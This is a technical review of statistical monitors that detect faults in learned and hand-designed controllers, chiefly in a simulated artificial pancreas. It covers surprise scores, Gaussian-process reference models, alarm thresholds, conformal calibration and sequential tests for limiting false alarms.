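Even in the fault-free loop in the first row, 42.5% of readings are more than 20% away from the prediction. This is probably because each prediction is computed from the previous one, so the predicted curve cannot follow the day's random fluctuations and drifts away from the real one. The later surprise monitor avoids this by starting each prediction from the latest measured state.

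A calibration error of 20% reduces the share of accurate readings from 57.5% to 32.1%, while a lag of 20 minutes reduces it only to 53.5%. This is partly because zone A allows an error of up to 20%, and the calibration fault can use up that whole margin by itself. When glucose is falling by 3 mmol/L per hour, 15 minutes of extra lag adds an error of 0.75 mmol/L, or 11% at a glucose level of 7, so many such readings stay in zone A. The four-point drop with lag may also be due to chance. Even if the 240 readings were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 4.5 points between two runs, and successive glucose readings are far from independent.

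The percentages also can't distinguish a bad sensor from an unstable patient. A poorly calibrated sensor in a stable patient gives 32.1% accurate readings, and a good sensor in a highly variable patient gives 36.6%. The shape of the cloud of points helps a little because, according to Avila and Martínez, calibration error shifts the points upwards from the diagonal, while higher variability spreads them out.

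Surprise rose with a 20-minute sensor lag and the grid hardly changed, but the two studies are too different to show that surprise is better at detecting lag. The 2013 study used a different model of the patient (Bergman's minimal model) and a loop under near-optimal control, and the 2014 paper gives no numbers for the size of the rise. The same researchers returned to the grid in *A grid-based tool for optimal performance monitoring of a glycemic regulator* (Martinez and Avila, 2015). They replaced the specification with one based on a linearly solvable decision process and again compared it with sensor readings.

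### A change that should not raise an alarm

All the 2014 faults were meant to raise surprise. A monitor also has to stay quiet when something changes harmlessly, and the only test of this is in the 2012 study. Ávila and Martínez halved every meal for a patient on a fuzzy controller. Glucose levels were lower, the controller gave less insulin, and surprise showed no significant change. When they instead capped the insulin dose, glucose rose after meals and surprise showed two peaks. (They state the cap as 35 mU/L, which is a concentration and not a rate, so its severity is unclear.)

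That is the desired pattern, but the result doesn't apply to the later Gaussian-process version, which also compares insulin actions and could respond differently to smaller meals.

Other simulations in the study ran for two days. A learned policy controlled the loop on the first day, and on the second the researchers either increased the patient's variability or switched to a PID, expert or fuzzy controller. Surprise rose as glucose left the normal range. In a separate comparison of the controllers, surprise under PID settled at a constant value, which Ávila and Martínez attribute to a steady supply of new surprising data. A monitor that detects only sudden rises could miss a controller that is consistently bad from the start.

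### How strong the evidence is

The results are mostly descriptions of curves. None of the studies reports a false-alarm rate, a detection rate or an average delay before detection, and a word like "quickly" is no substitute for a measured delay. Even if some threshold had produced no false alarms during the 9.5 usable hours before a fault, the true rate could still be more than seven a day at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming false alarms occur at random at a constant rate. Simulating many more fault-free hours would have taken little computing time.

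The tests also include no comparison with a simpler alarm. In several of the pancreas tests, glucose became clearly too high or too low, and an alarm that compared glucose with fixed limits would have detected that too. The fuzzy controller already has such a limit, which stops the pump at 3 mmol/L. Surprise would have to warn earlier than glucose limits, or detect faults they miss, to justify two Gaussian processes and a stored policy. The learned controller at σ = 0.50 might be an example, but it is a single case.

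Most of the changes were large as well as sudden. Variability rose up to fivefold, sensor lag fourfold, and insulin sensitivity went nearly to the ends of its scale. Avila and Martínez added windowed surprise to reveal gradual deterioration, but they describe no fault in which a controller gets slightly worse each day. They also tried only a few window lengths, and the way data are combined can greatly affect the results. In simulations for *Mutual Information Surprise*, which did not test fault detection, cumulative Bayesian surprise rose while a rolling version fell on the same data.

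For learned controllers, the biggest gap in these tests is the choice of faults. The 2014 pancreas tests put controller faults in the two hand-designed controllers. The learned policy was tested with changes in the patient, but it was compared with a reference derived from itself. No pancreas test used a policy that had been badly trained or had learned to exploit an error in the simulator. The random forces in the car test come closest to such a fault, but a learned dosing policy is unlikely to fail by acting at random. It would more probably give plausible but slightly wrong doses in states that were rare in training.

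The reference model and the test patient also came from the same simulator, so the tests did not include the mismatch between a simulated patient and a real one. That mismatch could raise the normal level of surprise enough to hide some smaller faults. Avila and Martínez wrote in 2014 that clinical tests were still pending, and none of their later papers discussed here reports any.

Web searches found no replication by another group and no use of the monitor outside these simulations, but they could easily have missed work listed only in citation databases. Other researchers have continued to work on fault detection for the artificial pancreas with different methods. For example, the 2021 paper *A hybrid automata approach for monitoring the patient in the loop* uses a bank of observers, programs that estimate the system's state from a model, and looks for faults by comparing their predictions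 with the measurements.

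## Scoring the observed state change directly

A simpler monitor keeps only the reference model and checks each measured state change against the model's prediction. If the model predicts that glucose will fall by 0.2 mmol/L, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and glucose rises by 0.1, that reading alone is reason to suspect a fault. Robotics researchers have tested several monitors of this kind since 2023, some on learned policies.

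### Two scores from one prediction

Let the reference model predict a change with mean $m_p$ and standard deviation $s_p$, and let $\Delta$ be the change that the sensor then records. The standardised error is

$$z=\frac{\Delta-m_p}{s_p},$$

and the negative log likelihood is

$$-\ln p(\Delta)=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi s_p^2)+\tfrac12z^2 .$$

The second quantity is Shannon surprise with a probability density in place of a probability. If the state has several components, the squared Mahalanobis distance takes the place of $z^2$:

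$$d^2=(\Delta-m_p)^{\top}\Sigma_p^{-1}(\Delta-m_p),$$

where $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance matrix of the prediction. When the components are independent, $d^2$ is the sum of their squared standardised errors.

In the catheter example, $z=3$, so $z^2=9$ and the negative log likelihood is 3.12. Measuring glucose in milligrams per decilitre would raise the negative log likelihood to 6.01 but leave $z^2$ at 9. Where the reference model has no data and $s_p$ is about 1, an error of 0.3 mmol/L gives a $z^2$ of only 0.09. The negative log likelihood for the same error is 0.96, well above the −0.88 of a typical reading in a familiar state, because its first term grows with $s_p$. It can therefore flag an unfamiliar state even when the prediction was good.

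Stepwise surprise is closely related. If both models predict with the same standard deviation $s$, the logarithm in its formula vanishes, $s^2/2s^2$ cancels the $-\tfrac12$, and what remains is

$$S_{\text{step}}=\frac{(m_p-m_g)^2}{2s^2}.$$

This is half the squared standardised gap between the two means. The direct score has the same form, but uses the measured change in place of the observed model's mean. In the catheter example, both scores are 4.5 if the measured change equals the observed model's mean.

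A measured change contains noise that the observed model's mean partly averages out. In a healthy loop, $z^2$ averages 1, and with Gaussian noise $|z|$ exceeds 3 about 0.27% of the time. At 240 readings a day, this happens about once every day and a half.

### What the second model contributes

Without an observed model, the monitor needs no 200-step preparatory phase or rules for storing and replacing examples. It also responds fully to the first faulty reading, whereas stepwise surprise stays low while the observed model is still uncertain.

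Direct scoring gives no estimate of how the faulty loop now behaves. An observed model might show that glucose now rises by 0.1 mmol/L per step despite extra insulin, which would help someone choose a remedy. The direct score shows only that recent changes were improbable. A monitor could recover some of the missing information by storing recent data and fitting a second model after an alarm.

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) describe a camera-based monitor for a robotic crane in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*. One network estimates hidden properties such as motor strength from recent states and actions, and another predicts the next state. The monitor scores both the prediction error and the estimated properties by their Mahalanobis distance from normal runs. In tests on 240 real trajectories, the estimated properties identified which motor had weakened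 in 88% of cases when the loss of strength was within the range simulated in training. Human operators drove the crane, so the tests did not involve a learned controller.

A designer also has to choose which action to give the reference model. If the model receives the running controller's actual action, the score measures whether the sensor, pump and patient respond as expected. A badly tuned controller can then get a low score, because its wrong doses have their normal effects. If the model receives the action that the reference policy would have chosen, as in Avila and Martínez's monitor, a wrong dose also contributes to the score. Calculating both scores takes little computation, and a high score in only the second would suggest that the controller is at fault. But the reference model learned mostly from the reference policy's actions, so its predictions for other doses may be poor.

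### Combining several steps

A single score may miss a small fault that lasts. The sum of $z^2$ over a 20-step window is about 20 in a healthy loop. If every change is one standard deviation too high, the expected sum is 40, which a healthy loop would exceed only 0.5% of the time. If the shift moved every change in the window equally, the windowed surprise of Avila and Martínez would be unaffected.

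That calculation assumes independent errors, and real errors are not independent. If one glucose reading is 0.2 mmol/L too high, the change before it looks 0.2 too large and the change after it 0.2 too small. Mistakes in the reference model also repeat whenever the loop returns to a similar state. Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and Barreau (2026), in *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes*, correct for both. They fit one Gaussian process to normal data and split each error in its predictions into four parts:

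- noise in the system and the measurements
- a real difference in how the system behaves
- the Gaussian process's own error
- the effect of starting the prediction from a noisy state

Only the second part is a fault. The other three determine the covariance matrix of the whole error sequence, and the monitor uses this matrix to compute a single $d^2$. It then calculates how often a fault-free sequence would give a larger value, using the chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared independent standard normal variables.

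The example is a pendulum whose restoring force is offset by 0.3 radians. The Gaussian process learns normal motion from just ten trajectories of 14 steps each. The method requires known noise variances and a system without outside inputs. A loop with a fixed policy can meet the second condition because the policy computes each action from the state, but a patient's meals would violate it because they are an outside input.

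### The surprise index

Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, use almost the same calculation. Their surprise index is the total probability of all outcomes less probable than the one observed:

$$\mathrm{SI}(y)=\sum_{y':\,P(y')<P(y)}P(y').$$

This is a different quantity from Warren Weaver's index of the same name, and its scale runs the other way from most surprise scores: 1 means unsurprising and 0 means extremely surprising. For Gaussian predictions, the sum becomes an integral with a closed form,

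$$\mathrm{SI}(y)=P\big(\chi^2_n>d^2\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of measured values. A single glucose change with $z=1$ has an index of 0.32, and one with $z=3$ has an index of 0.0027.

The index ranks an observation among the outcomes the model predicts. A negative log likelihood of 3.12 is hard to interpret without knowing the units and the usual score. If the model is correct, the index is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the units or the number of measurements, so its average is 0.5.

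Ratheesh and colleagues checked this on a simulated spacecraft near a halo orbit in the Sun–Earth system, with 100 runs at each of five levels of sensor noise. The average index was 0.5 when the noise matched the model. It fell to 0 when the noise variance was 1.5 or 2 times the assumed value, and rose to 1 when it was half or three-quarters of that value. An index that stays near 1 therefore also means the model is wrong, although the error is harmless in this case.

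A policy trained by reinforcement learning then steered the spacecraft, making 15 corrections in one circuit. The runs started with one, three or five times the position uncertainty used in training. In all three sets, the spacecraft followed the intended orbit for more than two-thirds of the circuit, with an average index of about 0.5. The index fell as trajectories began to diverge, and fell earlier when the initial uncertainty was larger. The paper mentions thruster misfires as a reason for using the index, but these tests did not include one.

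The index in these tests was cumulative, so it reacts slowly to a late fault. Each measurement had six components, and a single measurement with $d^2=20$ has an index of 0.003. If it arrives after 99 ordinary, independent measurements, the total $d^2$ is about 614 with 600 degrees of freedom, and the index is about 0.34. Using only recent measurements would avoid this dilution. It would also reduce the computation needed to invert the joint covariance matrix, which was the reason the researchers evaluated only 100 measurements per trajectory.

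### Forecasts several seconds ahead

The monitors above score one-step predictions, individually or in combination. In *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Marco, Morley and Tomlin (2023) instead forecast the next three seconds of a four-legged robot's path and compare the whole forecast with the path the robot took. They repeat this at every time step.

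The state is the robot's position and heading, and the actions are its commanded forward speed and turning rate. A Gaussian process predicts the next state, and repeated use of its predictions gives a path. The monitor samples $R=20$ paths of $H=30$ steps from the same starting point and computes

$$L=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\lVert\hat x_{t+h}-\tilde x^{(r)}_{t+h}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_n^2},$$

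where $\hat x$ is the observed state, $\tilde x^{(r)}$ is a sampled one and $\sigma_n^2$ is the measurement noise.

Marco and colleagues derive this score from the KL divergence between the predicted states and the same states after the observations have updated the prediction. Up to a constant, however, the score is an estimate of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{prior}\,\|\,\text{posterior})-\ln p(\hat x),$$

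which is Bayesian surprise plus Shannon surprise. They treat the last term as constant, but it changes with every new observation. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) is closer to the original idea of Bayesian surprise. It uses a world model, a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, and compares the model's estimates of the hidden state with and without the new observation.

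The average squared distance in $L$ also includes the spread of the sampled paths, so an uncertain forecast raises the score even when its mean is exactly right. A Mahalanobis distance would instead divide by that uncertainty. Using $L$ therefore makes model quality especially important, and Marco and colleagues concentrate on improving the model.

A standard kernel such as the Matérn kernel judges similarity only by the distance between two inputs. Theirs combines 1,500 cosine functions, with frequencies fitted to data from a simulator, a simple physical model or the robot itself:

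$$k(z,z')=\sum_j v_j\cos(\omega_j^{\top}z+\varphi_j)\cos(\omega_j^{\top}z'+\varphi_j).$$

Here $z$ combines a state and an action, and $v_j$ sets how far the weight of each cosine may vary. The same functions also give the model a nonzero initial prediction of the robot's motion. In the robot test, this "domain knowledge" came from ten minutes of the robot walking normally.

A Unitree Go1 then walked in a circle three metres across while a rope pulled it, rocks lay in its path, or someone prodded it with a pole. The table gives the percentage of time steps that each model flagged.

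| Condition | Domain-informed kernel | Matérn kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 1.8% | 87% |
| Rope | 66.7% | 92.5% |
| Rocks | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Prodding | 79.0% | 97.3% |

The Matérn version is useless as an alarm because it flags most of normal walking. Each disturbance affected only part of the route, so the domain-informed figures are not detection rates. For example, the monitor correctly raised no alarm when the rope was slack. In a separate test of prediction accuracy, the domain-informed kernel had a lower error with a quarter of the training data than either of two standard kernels had with all of it.

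The researchers scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 offline, across all four conditions, and flagged values above 0.5. A deployed monitor could not do this, because it would not know the highest score in advance. The robot followed a simple proportional steering rule, so the experiment tested changes in terrain and outside forces but not mistakes by a learned policy.

### Recent tests on learned policies

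Two 2026 studies fill that gap. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) monitored learned policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot 50 times a second. It computes a negative log likelihood for each measured quantity, such as a joint's position, and checks for both a high average and extreme values in any single quantity. It caught 54 of 63 faulty runs, with one false alarm in 15 normal runs. Adding a simple check for measurements outside their usual range raised the total caught to 56. The best competing method that could score every run caught 18, with two false alarms.

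The faults included pushes, extra loads, motor failures, delays and sensor noise. During setup, the monitor also revealed wrist controllers with gains that were too low, the kind of tuning fault that concerned Avila and Martínez. In simulation, scoring by the worst single quantity worked better than averaging all quantities, probably because averaging over the whole body hides a fault in one joint. For most tasks, though, the model reconstructs the current measurement from a history that includes it. Only the version for walking at a commanded speed predicts the measurement from the previous state and action.

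Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested policies that had learned surgical tasks from human demonstrations. Their world model turns Gaussian noise into a plausible compressed camera view four steps ahead, given recent views and the actions commanded in between. To score a real view, the monitor runs this process backwards and measures how far the resulting noise value is from the centre of the Gaussian. If the prediction were a one-dimensional Gaussian, running the process backwards would mean subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the score would be $z^2$.

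With a camera on the robot's wrist, this score detected 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful runs. The average delay for detected failures was 0.98 seconds. It detected 98.7% of the failures that the researchers induced and 87.8% of the 90 that the policies produced on their own. Leaving out the commanded actions reduced overall detection to 83.4%, and a fixed camera reduced it to 46.2%. The score may also be less effective when the recent history is already abnormal, because the prediction starts from that history.

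Other work disagrees about which score is best. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared plain prediction error with the model's own uncertainty on a two-armed robot that a technician controlled remotely. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) artificially altered recordings of a simple pushing task. The measures in the table differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

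| Study and measure | Standardised error | Plain prediction error | Predicted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, detection rate | 95.6% | 19.7% | 4.1% |
| Ward and colleagues, accuracy | not tested | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| Or, area under the ROC curve | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.828 |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen altered recording scores higher than a normal one. Because Or standardised the errors by the disagreement among five networks, which need not match the actual noise, the lack of improvement is unsurprising. The test also favours prediction error, because each artificial change affected only the positions or only the commands. Ward and colleagues had only 16 test trajectories, too few to settle a difference of four points. The surgical results are the strongest evidence for standardising, provided that the model represents normal variation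 well.

A separate reference model may not always be necessary. The policy in *JEPA Policy* (2026) is already trained to predict a compressed description of a future observation, which a monitor could compare with what the robot later observes.

### Surprise as a trigger for updating the model

A controller can also use surprise to decide when to relearn. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) defines surprise as the negative log likelihood of the next observation. Its controller plans a short sequence of actions with a learned model, applies the first and replans. After each observation, it adjusts the model to make that observation more probable. The safety margin it keeps from its limits grows in proportion to surprise.

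In simulation, the dynamics of a system with two state variables changed abruptly at step 300. Surprise rose sharply, the model updated in a burst, and the controller again tracked its target well while staying within its limits. A controller with a fixed model had a persistent error, and one with a fixed safety margin was safe but overly cautious. The adaptive controller also recovered when the sensor drifted or the dynamics changed gradually.

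The mathematics needs some repair before anyone copies the design. The text says that high surprise speeds up adaptation, but the proof of bounded updates limits the step size to

$$\frac{\eta}{1+S},$$

which shrinks as the surprise $S$ grows. The proof also assumes that $S$ is never negative, and a negative log likelihood can be. With the noise levels in the simulation, an accurate prediction would have a surprise of roughly −5 nats. Taken literally, the safety margin would then be negative and would relax the limits. Half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is never negative, would avoid this problem.

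Adaptation also removes the evidence of a lasting fault, so a monitor that must report such faults still needs a fixed reference model. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, a robot monitor that checks planned actions against a separately trained world model with fixed parameters.

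## Setting the threshold and limiting false alarms

Using a surprise curve as an alarm requires a threshold. Avila and Martínez plot surprise in their 2014 journal paper but set no alarm threshold. The paper's only thresholds determine which examples the observed model stores and when the policy search stops. Avila and Martinez likewise only plot the curve for the simulated car. The 2012 conference paper by Ávila and Martínez has no alarm threshold either, and the abstract of the 2015 paper by Martinez and Avila describes a surprise measure but mentions no threshold for it.

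A monitor in service must check for a fault every six minutes, using only the curve up to that moment. This is harder than judging a finished plot by eye when you already know that the fault starts at hour 12.

### The price of a low false-alarm rate

Readings every six minutes require 240 decisions a day. If each decision has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a common choice in statistics, a healthy loop produces an average of 12 false alarms a day. Few patients would keep such a monitor switched on. Limiting false alarms to one a week requires a rate of about 1 in 1,680 readings.

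The squared standardised error $z^2$, the direct score that needs only the reference model, illustrates this trade-off. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, $z^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate. The table also lists the average delay before an alarm for a small fault, which shifts every error by two standard deviations, and for a large fault, which shifts every error by four.

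| False alarms | Rate per reading | Threshold for $z^2$ | Delay, small fault | Delay, large fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 a day | 1 in 20 | 3.84 | 12 min | 6 min |
| 1 a day | 1 in 240 | 8.2 | 31 min | 7 min |
| 1 a week | 1 in 1,680 | 11.8 | 79 min | 8 min |
| 1 a month | 1 in 7,200 | 14.5 | 2.8 hours | 10 min |
| 1 a year | 1 in 87,600 | 19.3 | 12 hours | 17 min |

A higher threshold hardly delays the alarm for a large fault, but it can delay the alarm for a small one until it is too late to help. Suppose that an alarm has to come within an hour to prevent harm. With a threshold that gives one false alarm a week, the monitor misses 45% of the small faults, compared with fewer than one in a thousand at a threshold that gives 12 false alarms a day.

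The right balance also depends on how often real faults occur. If a patient's controller has one real fault a month and the monitor gives one false alarm a week, about four out of five alarms are false even if the monitor never misses a fault. Someone used to false alarms may be slow to react to a real one.

### Why chi-squared thresholds do not fit surprise

The chi-squared test is the standard way to turn a prediction error into an alarm. *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor* (Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) applies it to an artificial pancreas. A Kalman filter predicts the next glucose reading from a linear model and corrects itself after each measurement. The test squares the prediction error, divides the result by the error's normal variance and raises an alarm if the value exceeds 3.84. In an eight-hour simulation without a fault, the false alarm rate agreed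 with the intended 5%, as expected, because the simulated patient was the same linear model that the filter used.

In *Real-time detection of Glucose Sensor and Insulin Pump Faults*, Del Favero, Monaro and colleagues (2014) fitted a linear model to each of 100 virtual patients in a detailed simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal tests. They flagged any reading more than three standard deviations from the model's prediction. They estimated that about 99.5% of normal readings would fall within these limits if the model were exact and the noise Gaussian. In the runs without a fault, 620 of 28,731 readings (2.2%) fell outside. With a reading every five minutes, that is about six false alarms a day instead of the expected one or two.

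The errors also came in clusters. A second alarm required three flagged readings in a row. If flags occurred independently at a rate of 2.2%, about 0.05% of four-hour blocks would contain such a run. The observed figure was 18.6% (223 of 1,200 fault-free blocks), or roughly one false alarm a day. This may be partly because the method ignores flagged readings when it updates its prediction, so a bad prediction can persist.

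Windowed surprise necessarily has this problem because two successive windows of 20 state changes share 19 of them. A day contains only 12 windows that don't overlap. An ordinary disturbance that pushes surprise above the threshold can keep it there for two hours, so the rate per reading is a poor predictor of how often the alarm will sound. With 5% of readings above the threshold, a patient might get 12 separate alarms in a day or a single alarm lasting 72 minutes, so it makes more sense to count episodes.

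Both surprise measures compare two fitted models, one of which changes as it gains and loses examples. They therefore do not have a chi-squared distribution, and no standard table gives the values they should take in a healthy loop.

Even the direct score depends on a fitted standard deviation, and small errors in it matter most when the target rate is low. If the reference model's standard deviation is 20% too small, a threshold set for 12 false alarms a day produces 28 a day, and a threshold set for one a week produces ten a week.

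### Thresholds from fault-free data

An alternative is to run the healthy loop, record its surprise and set the threshold near the top of the recorded values. This works for any score, however complicated its formula, but it assumes that the loop will continue to behave as it did during the recording.

Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate requires a long recording. If the target is one false alarm in 1,680 readings, or about one a week, the threshold can be set to the highest score in a week-long recording. Assuming independent readings, this leaves a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is more than double the target. Using the tenth-highest score from ten weeks of recording reduces that chance to 0.5%. Windowed surprise requires far more data, because collecting 1,680 non-overlapping windows of 20 changes takes 140 days.

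Extreme value theory tries to get by with less. It models only the upper tail of the scores. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale $\beta$ and a shape $\xi$. If a fraction $p_u$ of fault-free scores exceed $u$, the threshold for a smaller false-alarm rate $p$ is

$$c=u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{p}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

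When $\xi=0$, the second term becomes $\beta\ln(p_u/p)$. This is the right shape for squared Gaussian errors.

Suppose that 2% of fault-free readings exceed $u$ and that $\beta$ is 1 nat. For one false alarm a week, the threshold should be 3.5 nats above $u$ if $\xi=0$, but 6.2 nats above if $\xi=0.3$. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the shape $\xi$, which has to be estimated from the data. A month of readings would supply 144 values above $u$, but with overlapping windows many would belong to the same few disturbances. A common remedy is to keep only the highest value from each cluster, which leaves fewer values to fit. The resulting threshold is approximate and doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate. Because it is extrapolated from the recording, it also can't allow for harmless disturbances of a kind that never occurred during that time.

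### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction gives an exact guarantee without assuming any particular distribution. It requires only that the old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of $N$ old scores, then the new score satisfies

$$P\big(s_{N+1}\le s_{(k)}\big)\ge\frac{k}{N+1}.$$

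The new score is equally likely to have any of the $N+1$ ranks, and for $k$ of those ranks it is at most $s_{(k)}$.

Successive surprise values are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before, but whole days might be. Suppose a designer simulates 99 fault-free days and records the highest surprise on each. If the days are exchangeable and the threshold is the 95th smallest of these values, a new fault-free day has at most a 5% chance of producing an alarm. If alarms on one day a week are acceptable, the threshold can be the 86th smallest. Overlapping windows no longer matter, because each day contributes only one value.

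Simulating 99 days takes little computing time. Collecting them from a real patient takes more than three months, during which the sensor ages, the seasons change and the patient's insulin needs may shift, so the days may not be exchangeable. Using simulated days to set the threshold for a real patient is worse, because the guarantee would then cover only new simulated days.

The guarantee is also an average over patients. If the 99 days come from 99 different patients, a 5% chance of an alarm could mean that every patient has one on about 18 days a year, or that one patient in 20 has one every day and the others never do. Calibrating on each patient's own data avoids this problem but requires the long wait.

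In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) use the same mathematics to limit missed faults instead of false alarms. Their monitor alerts a test pilot to abort a manoeuvre a quarter of a second before the aircraft becomes unsafe, which in the experiments meant a sideways acceleration of at least 0.5 g. They simulated aircraft with randomly varied properties until they had 50 unsafe flights. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the score compares the prediction's distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one. The threshold comes from the scores of the 50 unsafe flights, so the guarantee limits the share of unsafe flights without a timely warning but does not limit false alarms.

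Feldman and colleagues calibrated the monitor on ten different data sets and tested it on 500 flights. The rate of missed warnings stayed below the chosen limit. They measured false alarms separately, and the monitor produced fewer than most of the alternatives. A simple score based on the predicted sideways acceleration did at least as well, but it used the definition of an unsafe flight directly, which is possible only when the definition is that simple.

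A designer could simulate 50 blocked catheters and record the highest surprise in the first hour of each. If the threshold were set at the fifth-lowest of these peaks, the monitor would miss at most 10% of similar blockages. The guarantee would not cover other faults or milder blockages. If this threshold is lower than the one calculated from fault-free days, no threshold meets both targets, and the designer has to accept more missed blockages or more false alarms, or find a better score.

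A Bayesian model's estimate of its own uncertainty may still need calibration. *Neural Predictive Monitoring and a Comparison of Frequentist and Bayesian Approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of a monitor that uses a neural network to predict whether a system can reach an unsafe state, and rejects predictions that are probably wrong. On six simulated systems, the frequentist version, which uses conformal prediction, consistently outperformed the Bayesian one. The monitors did not use surprise, but the result is a reason to check a Gaussian process's standard deviations against data before basing a threshold on them.

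### Tests that accumulate evidence

All the thresholds so far apply to a single score, which may cover a window or a day. A sequential test instead adds up evidence from every reading and stops once there is enough. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test to limit the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

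A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Engineers use supermartingales to prove that a controller is safe or will reach its goal. In one of the paper's examples, a robot's distance from its target falls on average at every step, which proves that the robot will reach it. The proof relies on a model of the robot, so it can fail if the real ground is more slippery than in the model. The monitor checks whether the distance is still falling as fast as the proof requires.

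It does this by placing imaginary bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The step then produces a score $W$, and the wealth is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda W.$$

The score is never below −1, so wealth can't become negative. As long as the proof's condition holds, the average score is zero or less, so no betting strategy gains on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so raising the alarm at 20 limits the lifetime risk of a false alarm to 5%. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each reading would almost certainly raise one within a day.

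In the robot example, a forward step scores −¼ and a slip scores ¾. The robot normally slips a quarter of the time, so the average score is zero. With a stake of one half, each slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot begins to slip half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

The guarantee can greatly delay the detection of weak faults. In a building-heating test, the best version of the monitor detected a 12% loss of heating in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. Detecting an 8% loss took 3,043. At one reading every six minutes, these delays would be three days and almost 13 days. In another test, a controller applied 5% less control than it should have. This broke the condition at every step, yet each of the three versions missed the fault in more than half of the runs.

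The best version in the heating test set its stake mainly from past scores in similar states. Of the other two versions, one weighted all past scores equally and one favoured recent scores, and neither detected either heating loss in any run. The condition failed in only some states, and good results in other states hid the losses. A glucose monitor could have the same problem if a controller gave wrong doses only at high glucose levels.

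The same bet works with the squared standardised error. The score $z^2-1$ is never below −1, and it averages zero in a healthy loop if the reference model's standard deviation is correct. With a stake of 0.2, a reading with $z=3$ multiplies the wealth by 2.6, and a perfect prediction multiplies it by 0.8. Starting from a wealth of 1, the small fault from the first table triggers an alarm after about seven readings, or 42 minutes.

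However, the fault will seldom begin when the monitor starts. Over a healthy day the wealth typically shrinks to less than a thousandth of its value, and after a healthy month the same fault would take almost two days to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues reduce this delay by holding back part of the initial wealth and using it to open new accounts later. Suppose the monitor opens one account a day, the first with 61% of the initial wealth and the $n$-th with $1/n^2$ times as much as the first. A fault that begins when the thirtieth account opens then takes about 22 readings, or a little over two hours, to detect.

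A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test is simpler. The monitor raises its wealth back to 1 whenever it falls below 1. These resets make an eventual false alarm certain, but an alarm threshold of 1,680 guarantees an average of at least 1,680 readings between false alarms. The small fault then takes about 16 readings to detect, compared with 13 for the single-reading threshold at the same false alarm rate. Unlike that threshold, the CUSUM test doesn't require Gaussian or independent errors, but the expected value of $z^2$, given everything observed so far, must not exceed 1.

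That condition is still easy to break. If the reference model's standard deviation is 20% too small, $z^2$ averages 1.56 in a healthy loop, and with a stake of 0.2, wealth typically grows from 1 to 20 in about six hours. A sequential test accumulates evidence of a poor reference model as efficiently as evidence of a fault. Designers can allow for this by dividing $z^2$ by a safety factor before betting, but small faults then take longer to detect.

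### Common causes of false alarms

A mathematically correct threshold will still produce too many false alarms if the fault-free data leave out ordinary events. Several such events are predictable in an artificial pancreas.

Patients vary from week to week, and windowed surprise reacts even to a rise in σ from 0.10 to 0.15. If a real patient drifts between these levels for harmless reasons, a threshold set at the lower level will cause alarms in ordinary weeks. The calibration data should cover all the variability the designer considers acceptable, although the monitor will then miss changes within those limits. The designer has to set the limits before anyone can count false alarms, because they determine which alarms are false, including any alarm for the learned controller that stayed in range at σ = 0.50.

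The monitor should stay silent during its 2.5-hour warm-up, and a plain alarm for high and low glucose should run in its place. The designer should also leave this period out of the calibration data, because a few high surprise values from the start of each run could raise the threshold for the rest of the day.

Sensors can produce brief errors without being broken. Del Favero and colleagues describe spikes, which are isolated readings with a very large error, usually because the patient moved. Pressure on the sensor, as when the patient rolls onto it during sleep, makes it read too low for several minutes. Such a reading can set off a false low-glucose alarm and make the controller stop insulin unnecessarily. Del Favero and colleagues' three-standard-deviation test caught 84% to 87% of spikes of 10 mg/dL (0.56 mmol/L) or more, but only 62% of spikes of 7.5 mg/dL, which look much like ordinary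 sensor noise.

With stepwise surprise or the direct score, requiring three high values in a row removes most alarms caused by single spikes but delays a real alarm by at least 12 minutes. The rule does not help with windowed surprise computed from measured changes, because a single spike can keep that score high for two hours. There, the monitor has to remove the spike before calculating the score.

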